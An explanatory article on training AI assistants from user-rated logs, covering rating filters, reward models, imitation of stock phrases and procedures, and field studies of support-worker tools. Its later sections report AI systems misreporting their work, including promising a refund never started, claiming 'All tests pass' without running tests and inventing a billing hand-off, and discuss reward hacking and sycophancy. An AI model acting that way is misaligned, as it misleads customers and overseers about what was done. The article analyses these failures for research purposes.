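# Training AI assistants on past conversations that users rated highly

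## How rated conversations become training data

Companies that run AI assistants usually store the assistants' conversations, and some also have records from human staff who did the same work before. Users rate some of these conversations with a thumbs-up, a heart, stars or a survey. A developer can train the next assistant on the conversations and ratings together, so that it copies replies users liked or writes new ones they are likely to like. Developers have used versions of this method for general chatbots and small-talk bots, and it applies equally to customer-support tools and coding agents.

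### From a support chat to a training example

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid. An employee asks for the order number and a photo, gets both, and replies that a new lid will ship within two days. The customer writes "great, thank you" and clicks the thumbs-up under the chat. The shop's software stores the messages in order with the thumbs-up attached.

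That stored text is the log. The operator is whoever wrote the shop's side of it. Here that is a human worker, but in a shop that already runs a chatbot it would be an earlier model. The thumbs-up is a rating, an explicit verdict by the user. The "great, thank you" is less explicit evidence. User signal is the broader term for both, and for anything else a user does that a developer might read as a verdict, such as complaining, continuing the chat or keeping an edit that a coding agent made.

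Before training, the developer splits the log into examples, each pairing one operator reply with everything that came before it. The grinder chat yields two examples, one for the reply asking for the order number and one for the reply promising a lid. Because the customer rated the whole conversation, the developer has to decide whether to apply the thumbs-up to both replies. Services that collect ratings on single replies avoid this choice, though a user may well give the last reply a thumbs-up because of something an earlier one got right.

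Underneath the assistant is a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This stage is pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set. When the chosen set consists of operator replies, the result is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. Write $x$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the operator's reply, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. Training then raises

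$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model. After "Could you send me your order", the token "number" becomes more probable. The formula has no term for whether the customer ever got a lid.

OpenAI's whole fine-tuning procedure used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining, according to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI therefore described fine-tuning as mostly bringing out abilities the model already had.

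### Three uses of a rating

A developer can use the rating as a filter, a label or a target, and this choice determines what happens to a badly rated reply.

In the simplest method, the rating filter, the developer keeps only the highly rated examples and trains the model to imitate them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) writes this as the ordinary imitation formula, except that a text counts in full if its average score is above a threshold and counts as zero otherwise. If the grinder customer had clicked thumbs-down, the filter would have removed both staff replies from the training set, and the model would have received no information that anything was wrong with them. It might still write something very similar, because it had learned the pattern in pretraining or from near-identical replies that got a thumbs-up. A strict filter also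 discards every conversation that nobody rated.

Developers can also keep badly rated replies in the training data and label them as bad. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code according to its score, then trained on everything. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. This lets the model learn from bad text without producing it by default. Their models were small (124 million parameters), and automatic scorers, not users, rated the text. The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 after plain imitation and 0.0011 with markers. Filtering also did well, and beat the markers on one of the three tasks, writing Python code that follows a style guide. Korbak and colleagues also tried training the model to make each token of a low-scored text less probable. Of all the methods they tested, the markers gave the best trade-off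 between reducing bad output and keeping general ability.

The label can hold more than one bit. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained on replies paired with whole comments, such as "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", and then asked the model for a reply that would earn a wholly favourable comment, $c^+$. In their notation, slightly simplified, the model aims at

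$$\pi(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, y)$$

which is the probability that the operator would write the reply, multiplied by the probability that a user would then praise it. A rating filter aims at the same product, because a reply enters the filtered set only if an operator wrote it and a user liked it. The filter simply learns nothing from the remainder. In pilot experiments Luo and colleagues' method matched or beat both a filter and reinforcement learning.

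Reinforcement learning makes the rating a target. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and outputs a predicted score. The assistant then writes replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that higher-scoring replies become more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a widely used version of this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of instruction-following models. The core of what their algorithm maximises, on average, is

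$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the second term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the assistant diverges from $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the imitation-trained model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

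A thumbs-down on the grinder chat now pushes the reward model towards a low score for replies of that kind. The assistant then becomes less likely to give such replies, even in wordings no operator ever used. It can also learn to give high-scoring replies that appear nowhere in the log.

The training data depends heavily on which replies the developer counts as bad. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a chatbot reply would receive a heart. They labelled a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and a good reply that the user read without reacting to got the same label as a useless reply.

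### Two early systems

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built what they called a self-feeding chatbot. It made small talk by choosing replies from a stock of about 128,000 human-written ones. They first trained it on up to 131,438 examples from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, then had more crowdworkers chat with it as users. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples that crowdworkers had rated used the conversation, including the user's latest message, to estimate whether the user was satisfied. If so, that message became a new example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologized and asked what it should have said, and the answer went into a separate set of corrections. Hancock and colleagues collected 60,000 examples of each kind and measured how often the bot picked the right reply from 20 candidates.

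| Training data | With 20,000 starting examples | With 131,000 starting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Plus 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| Plus 32,000 of the bot's own replies, filtered by estimated satisfaction | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| Plus 33,000 of the bot's own replies, unfiltered | 19.3% | 39.0% |

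The gains came from text that humans wrote, and they were large only where the starting data were scarce. Training the bot to imitate its own replies made it worse. With the smaller starting set, its score fell 11 points, and the filter recovered about three and a half of them. Hancock and colleagues attributed the filter's weakness to a difference in how users respond to bad and good replies. Bad replies draw a few stock reactions ("what are you talking about?"), and the classifier with 1,000 training examples caught 84% of them. After a very good reply, the conversation just looks normal. Even with 34,000 examples, a classifier for excellent replies was right at most 70% of the time, and only when it had to find just a tenth of them.

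The discouraging rows of the table are probably the ones relevant to a support tool. In small talk, either party could have said either line, so a bot can reasonably learn from a user's messages. But a customer's complaint about a grinder doesn't show a bot how the shop should answer it, and Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether imitating users would help where the two sides have different roles. On the other hand, their bot was very weak in its own role, and once answered a question about where to have a picnic with a remark about its knees.

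By 2022 OpenAI's models were writing some replies good enough to train other models on. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces entries from the company's index of its models. According to the entry for text-davinci-002, OpenAI trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, a method it called FeedME. Only samples with the top score were kept, so even those rated 6 were excluded. Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT project, said the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", according to a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about text-davinci-002.

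Many outsiders had assumed that the model was trained with reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's January 2022 announcement described that method at length and mentioned only in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" one. The successor, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also describes the older model as trained to imitate highly scored samples and the newer one as optimised against a reward model.

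### Paid labellers and users

Those 7s came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, not from customers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Besides the overall score from 1 to 7, they recorded particular faults, such as made-up facts or content unsuitable for a customer assistant. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even so, two contractors agreed on which reply was better only about 73% of the time.

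Customers usually rate by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, with no instructions and no obligation to rate. Han and colleagues describe this feedback as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial. They still prefer it to annotators' ratings because, they argue, annotators who follow a company's guidelines do not represent the people who use the product. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

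Users probably judge better whether a reply addressed their request, while labellers with time to check probably judge better whether its facts are right. An experiment that uses labellers' scores is therefore weak evidence about customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Keeping only replies that a trained contractor scored 7 removes many confident errors that a pleased customer would have approved.

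### The attraction and the difficulty

There is a good case for using rated conversations. The shop's staff had to answer the grinder customer anyway, so the text costs nothing extra, and more arrives every day. These conversations also cover what people really ask. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up about 18%. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over a version of the same base model trained on one such academic collection, although InstructGPT was also trained using human comparisons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports improvements from training directly on users' conversations and the corrections in them, and predicts major further gains if a deployed model keeps learning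 from its users.

Users usually don't say what they thought of a reply. *WildReward* (2026) reports that, of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, about 82% expressed no verdict on the preceding reply and 17% were negative. That leaves roughly 1% for praise.

The larger difficulty is that a rating is only a proxy for the service quality the shop wants, meaning a correct and honest reply that solves the customer's problem. The grinder customer clicked thumbs-up after reading a promise, up to two days before the lid was due to ship, and the log would look the same if the lid never shipped. A customer may also click thumbs-down on a faultless reply because it says, correctly, that the warranty has expired. Han and colleagues call their heart ratings "practical proxies" and say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

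None of the three uses corrects the mistake. A rating filter keeps the empty promise as an example to imitate, and a labelling scheme labels it "good". Reinforcement learning can make it more common than it was in the log, if the reward model learns to score promises highly. Rating gaming means raising ratings without improving the service, and operators, users and models can all do it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns in training to game ratings or any other reward. One form that user ratings may encourage is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. For example, an assistant might assure the customer that the lid must have cracked in the post when the photo shows that someone dropped the grinder.

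## How imitation copies phrasing and procedures

Some faults in an assistant trained on logs come from imitation, regardless of the ratings. Training makes the support staff's words more probable, and staff write many of the same words in every chat. The logs also omit some of the actions staff take and the reasons for them.

### Stock phrases

Suppose the coffee-grinder shop has 1,000 logged chats, and in 600 of them the first staff reply begins "I'm so sorry to hear that". Before fine-tuning, the model gives that opening a probability of 5%. Raising it to 60% increases the total log-probability of the training data by about 1,145, even after subtracting the decrease on the 400 chats that open differently. Now suppose the part number for a replacement lid appears in three chats, and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.1%. Learning it perfectly increases the total by only about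 21. A large model can learn both, but training pushes it much more strongly toward the apology.

Suppose a shop's staff open 60% of their chats with an apology. A model trained on those chats predicts accurately if it gives the apology a probability of 60%. But if the shop sets the model to always pick the most probable token, it may open nearly every chat with the apology, unless the customer's message points to a different opening. Training only on highly rated chats doesn't help much if staff apologise equally often in good and bad chats, because the rate stays at 60%.

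In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool that suggested replies to support staff at a large business-software company. The tool's developer had fine-tuned a GPT model on chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem. The tool had learned to associate good outcomes with two stock phrases, "I can definitely assist you with this!" and a cheerful offer to get the problem fixed "asap".

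It's unclear whether either phrase contributes to success. A worker probably writes "I can definitely assist" more often after recognising a problem they know how to fix, so the phrase would predict success even if customers didn't read it. In this tool, a human also read each suggestion before sending it and could then provide the help. A fully automated assistant can copy the same promise into chats about problems it can't solve.

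Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report similar habits in Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbots overused "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%), where the percentages are presumably shares of replies. The team wrote a linter, a program that checks text against fixed rules, to remove or reduce such phrases in the fine-tuning examples and in the conversations used as prompts in reinforcement learning. Repeated phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Because the team cleaned both kinds of data, this drop doesn't show how much of the habit came from imitation alone.

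A model copies from the current conversation as well as from its training data. To test this, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that an emoji could not earn a higher score. Emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the chatbot picked up the style of earlier turns and amplified it. This probably explains at least part of the rise, since next-token training teaches a model that earlier turns are a good guide to later ones. But the reward model could also have given higher scores to the excitable sentences that tend to come with emojis. A run with the emojis removed from the conversations as well would help separate the two explanations.

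### Steps without their reasons

A copied procedure can be wrong, which is worse than the mere irritation a copied apology usually causes. In the grinder chat, the employee asked for a photo, perhaps because the courier compensates the shop for breakages only when there is one. The log contains the request but not the courier's rule. A model trained on hundreds of such chats learns that complaints about grinders lead to photo requests, and it may well ask for a photo even when the complaint is about a strange noise.

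Policies that have lapsed cause a similar problem. Suppose that a faulty batch led the shop to replace lids without proof of purchase for two months last year, after which it went back to asking for receipts. In the chats from those months, staff agree to replacements at once, and customers probably rated those chats well. A model trained on the whole year will sometimes waive the receipt, and a rating filter makes this more likely by keeping more of the generous chats. This is a deduction from the training formula, not an experimental result. The formula includes the date and policy only if someone writes them into the conversation $x$. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that keeps policy in a separate knowledge base and a set of rules, both of which its developers can update. The system answers from these, asks a clarifying question or hands the conversation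 to a human.

Sentences that report an action are probably the most misleading ones to copy. For example, when a customer can't log in, a worker may reset the password in another program and type "I've reset that for you". If the log holds only the messages, the training example shows that sentence directly after the complaint. A model that copies it will tell customers about resets that never happened, even with no incentive to deceive them. *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, gives no data but offers further examples, including goodwill credits that the bot has no authority to grant and escalations to a "tier-two queue" that it can't reach.

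*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a conversation in which a customer-service model promises a refund without starting one. The customer refuses to send photos and insists on a refund. In its reasoning, which the paper prints separately from the reply, the model writes that it can't authorise compensation without evidence. Two messages later it tells the customer "I will initiate the refund process immediately", but the action recorded beside that message is an ordinary chat turn. Whether or not imitation taught the model to write that sentence, it would leave the customer expecting a refund.

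Coding agents make similar claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) checked agents' reports against logs of their actions. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no such command. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), GPT-4o acted as a bank's support agent and blamed a delay on a hand-off to a billing module, which appeared nowhere in its instructions. These cases resemble the unlogged password reset, but neither paper traces them to imitation, and reinforcement learning can also teach a model to claim work it hasn't done.

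Developers can test whether an assistant claims to have taken actions it didn't take. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), an agent must issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of its tools can issue credits. Developers can also reduce these false claims by logging actions along with messages in the training data. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) turns real service dialogues into training examples. Each example must keep every tool call (a command sent to other software) with its exact details, or include an empty list if the dialogue had no tool calls. A model trained this way can at least learn that "I've reset that for you" comes after a reset command.

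### Confusing causes with their traces

However, logging more information does not always improve a model. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. The first model's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. But it drives badly on the road, because the light now comes on only if the model has already braked. The second model is trained with the dashboard masked, so it has to use what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, to decide when to brake.

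A support log can contain a cue like that light. Suppose the shop's software inserts the line "replacement order created" as soon as a worker orders a lid. In the logs, staff promise a lid right after that line and almost never without it. A model can therefore predict the promise from the line without using the customer's description of the damage. Once the assistant takes over from the staff, nobody creates the order first, so the line doesn't appear and the assistant doesn't promise a lid. The usual check, which measures how well the model predicts logs kept out of training, wouldn't reveal the problem, because those logs contain the line too.

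De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not seen, but worse at playing. They also reproduce another team's results from simulated driving, comparing models with and without the car's past positions. The model with the history predicted held-out recordings better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it scored lower on distance driven (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

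In de Haan and colleagues' notation, imitation learns $p(A \mid X)$, the probability that the expert takes action $A$ when the input is $X$. A reliable assistant needs $p(A \mid \text{do}(X))$, the probability that the expert would take that action if somebody set $X$ by hand. Switching on the brake light by hand wouldn't make a driver brake, and typing "replacement order created" into a chat wouldn't convince a worker that the lid was broken. To address this, de Haan and colleagues train the model under many guesses about which inputs matter, then find the right guess by asking the expert about cases where the resulting models choose different actions, or by running the models and measuring how well they do.

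In a common version of the problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem, an imitator that sees its own history learns to repeat its last action because that usually matches what the expert did next. The emojis in Meta's chatbots look like a conversational version of this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, still counts causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It reports that each case so far has needed either its own fix or the demanding general remedy of having the expert correct the imitator as it works. It also cites researchers who attribute the errors instead to feedback, in which the imitator's actions lead it into situations unlike its training data. The practical advice for the shop is similar under either explanation, which is to test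 the assistant in conversations it conducts itself.

All of this evidence comes from cars, games and robots. Language models are first trained on far more varied data, which may make them less dependent on any one cue, so it's uncertain how often a support assistant would fail this way.

### Guesses that turn into evidence

A different error arises when staff acted on information that the log lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices lacks this knowledge, so when it has to choose, it can only pick at random, with a one-half chance of finding the prize. But once it has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the box opened in the records always contained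 one.

A support question that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention can be set up in the same way. A customer can't track an employee's hours during business trips. In the premium version of the software this should work, so a worker would look for a fault. In the standard version the feature is missing, and the customer has to upgrade. Suppose that staff see the version on their own screens, that the log omits it, and that half of the customers have each version. Staff start troubleshooting with 95% of premium customers and, by mistake, with 5% of standard ones. (These numbers are invented.)

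The model can't see the version, so it starts troubleshooting half the time. Suppose it does so here, and the customer answers that the menu has no such option. A premium customer would say that 20% of the time and a standard customer 90% of the time. Write $\theta$ for the version, $a$ for the model's first reply and $o$ for the customer's answer. A model that treats its own reply as if a worker had written it will in effect use

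$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

For the premium version this gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.81$$

But the model's reply was a guess, and a guess contains no information about which version the customer has. The term $P(a \mid \theta)$ should therefore drop out:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

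The probability of the premium version is then $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) \approx 0.18$. An assistant making the first calculation keeps troubleshooting a feature the customer probably never bought, and each message about settings adds to the false evidence.

Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model treats its own past choices as if an expert had made them. They simulated this with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others, and an expert who usually chose the best one. In one of three runs, the model picked the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When they made the model discount its own choices as evidence, it found the best machine in all three runs.

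Leo Gao made a related argument in a forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Call the unlogged information $h$. Predicting the operator's reply then means averaging over the possibilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

Drawing a reply from this average is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then replying as confidently as an operator who had seen it. Staff who can see the software version don't need to ask for it, so their logs contain few examples of asking, and the model doesn't learn to ask. Gao's main worry is that if the developer forgets to supply something that staff knew, the model fills the gap with a guess and gives no sign of it.

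Ortega and colleagues argue that more logs of the same kind would not solve the problem, even if they covered every possible conversation, because the hidden information shaped all of them. Their remedy for imitation is to let the model write its own replies during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have written at each point. This requires staff time, which training on old logs is meant to save. Ortega and colleagues also note that the effect is small when the conversation reveals the hidden fact. Adding the software version to both the logs and the assistant's input would remove most of the error here, if the developer realises it is missing.

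### Style without competence

In 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some reported near parity with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

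The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely an imitation model could be expected to match ChatGPT.

| Measure of style | No imitation | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
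| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation and 15 after training on the broad set of conversations, though its tone became more confident. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that imitating a better-informed source may teach a model to guess, a concern Gao also raised. They also found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

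Those base models were very weak by today's standards, and a current model would know many of the facts they lacked, but recent work finds a similar split in more advanced skills. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examined models trained to copy the written reasoning of a stronger model. A good reasoner writes more on harder problems. The trained models matched the stronger model's overall distribution of effort, but their effort on individual problems correlated only weakly with the stronger model's (0.32 on average). They mostly made their answers about 2.4 times longer than before training, regardless of difficulty.

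*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to copying. It compared a coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose recorded work the agent was trained on. The agent had learned Claude's full range of actions. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that copying the procedure may help an agent succeed, but the evidence is thin. Easier tasks could also explain such a small difference, by leading both models to take the same obvious approach.

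### Procedures worth copying

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much better when the task was narrow. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27. A support tool that handles only returns and broken parts is closer to this case than to a general chatbot. The imitation models' output also became less toxic because they copied ChatGPT's refusals to continue toxic text, which they could do without its underlying knowledge.

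Some habits of skilled staff are worth copying for a similar reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that top support workers often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend the chat solving the wrong problem. The reason for asking is mostly visible in the log, because the customer's description is vague and the answers change what the worker does next. An assistant facing an equally vague description has the same reason to ask.

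A model could probably copy the grinder shop's request for an order number without much risk, as long as it can look up orders as staff did. It can safely copy the photo request only while the courier's rule still applies, and the promise that "a new lid will ship within two days" only if it can order the lid.

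## How the skill of the original operators carries over

The quality of a copied procedure also depends on who wrote it. The grinder shop may have one worker who diagnoses most faults with two questions and another who promises replacements the shop doesn't owe, and plain imitation gives their replies equal weight. A developer who knows which workers are better can give their chats more weight. Otherwise the model learns a mix of all the workers' habits. Raw ratings can easily rank worse workers above better ones.

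### A tool trained on the best workers' chats

For the reply-suggesting tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the developer labelled each training chat with its outcome and flagged whether the software company considered the worker a "top" performer. A further round of training, similar to InstructGPT's, favoured replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

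The study covers 5,172 workers and about 3 million chats. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses, in chats that averaged 40 minutes. The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the introductory course and the budget limited the number of licences. Workers on the same team therefore got access in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how each worker changed after getting the tool with how workers without it changed over the same months.

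Before the tool, workers resolved 1.97 chats an hour on average. Access added 0.30, a gain of 15%. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. New staff with the tool did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six. (The 2023 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave slightly different figures, 14% on average and 34% for novices.)

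Most of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction in surveys did not change discernibly. Managers chose who got the tool first, so they could have favoured workers who were about to improve anyway. However, the estimated gain was larger when Brynjolfsson and colleagues based it on when the first worker in each team got access, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results to the main study.

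Among the most skilled workers, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these workers or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the data can't settle this because the study doesn't show how often skilled workers copied suggestions unchanged. According to the review, they may have relied on the tool too much or failed to adapt its output to what they knew.

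Weaker workers also came to write more like stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the tool. That is sizeable, since a skilled worker's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67 against each other. But similar wording doesn't establish similar skill, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT showed. Better evidence is that when the tool crashed, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. So they had probably learned something, although outages were rare and the only outcome measured was chat length.

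It's less clear how much of this came from the top workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't compare the tool with one trained without the "top" flag. The underlying GPT model already wrote fluent English, which probably explains why workers' English improved, especially in the Philippines. The tool also linked to the company's technical documents, which any worker could have read.

### Later field studies

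*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, randomised test that Alibaba ran in early 2024. The company had trained an assistant on its customer-service chats, order details and customer information. It gave the assistant to about half of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

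Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 stars, from a base of 3.46 out of 5. It did not affect how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 stars for workers in the lowest-rated fifth but fell by 0.28 for those in the highest-rated fifth, whose rate of repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues found that these top workers spent more time away in other chats when they used the assistant, and replied more slowly.

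The estimates for the top and bottom fifths may be too large. Ni and colleagues sorted workers by their average rating over the previous four weeks, which was based on only about 33 ratings each, so some workers in the bottom fifth had just been unlucky and would have improved anyway. Comparing them with equally low-rated workers who lacked the assistant should cancel this out, but it doesn't seem to have done so fully. Top-rated workers with the assistant fell by 0.16 stars, so an estimated effect of −0.28 implies that top-rated workers without it improved, whereas people picked for an unusually good month normally slip back. This problem is less likely to affect the rise in repeat contacts, because the researchers didn't sort workers by repeat contacts.

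Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas also found larger gains for newcomers in a year-long experiment with 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, access to suggested replies helped a new worker as much as nearly five months of experience. The suggestions made customers with repeat complaints hardly any happier, since better wording couldn't fix a recurring delivery problem.

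Weak workers have more room to improve, so almost any help could benefit them more than strong workers. Their larger gains therefore don't prove that these tools pass on strong workers' skill. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial company whose AI tool analysed recorded calls so that human trainers could give better feedback. The tool suggested no replies, yet calls still became 17% shorter for newer workers and only 7% shorter for long-serving ones.

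### What the model learns without a marker of skill

Most logs don't say which operators were good. A model trained on such a log learns a mixture, which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write in essentially this form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that operator $i$ would write reply $y$, and $w_i(x)$ is the probability that operator $i$ is the one writing in conversation $x$. The weights depend on how much each operator wrote, not on how skilled the operator was.

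Suppose a careful worker at the grinder shop answers 20 warranty questions a day and gets 95% right, while a hurried colleague answers 60 and gets 55% right. The hurried worker wrote three quarters of the examples, so a model that reproduces the mixture is right $0.25 \times 95\% + 0.75 \times 55\% = 65\%$ of the time. Paying staff by the number of chats they close would lower this figure if it led the hurried worker to hurry more.

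The weights also depend on the conversation so far, including the operator's own earlier messages. If the hurried worker writes curtly and never greets anyone, a curt opening is evidence that this worker is writing. A model that has opened a chat curtly will therefore be more likely to give the hurried worker's warranty advice too. Once someone has decided which operators are skilled, a developer can use this effect by adding an explicit marker to those operators' training examples and supplying the same marker when the assistant is in use, much as Korbak and colleagues did with their "good" marker.

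### Ranking operators fairly

Ranking staff by their ratings can be misleading because workers don't all get the same cases. For example, the grinder shop might send difficult complaints to its most experienced worker and simple delivery questions to a new one. The table shows invented results for 100 rated chats per worker.

| | New worker | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on easy cases | 81 of 90 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
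| Thumbs-up on hard cases | 3 of 10 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All cases | 84% | 59% |
| If half the cases were easy and half hard | 60% | 72.5% |

The new worker leads by 25 points overall, yet the experienced worker does better on easy cases and on hard ones. A developer who trained on the chats of the "top" worker would choose the wrong person. The last row corrects this by giving both workers the same mix of cases:

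$$\text{score}_i = \sum_d P(d)\, s_i(d)$$

where $s_i(d)$ is worker $i$'s share of thumbs-up on cases of difficulty $d$, and $P(d)$ is the share of such cases in a mix that is the same for everyone. The developer should judge difficulty from the customer's first message and order history. A label based on how the chat went would penalise skill, because a good worker can make a hard case look easy.

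Lenient customers distort rankings in the same way. If weekend shoppers give a thumbs-up to 90% of ordinary replies and weekday shoppers to 75%, an operator who works only weekends scores 15 points higher than an equally skilled one who works only weekdays. The same formula applies, with $d$ as the type of customer.

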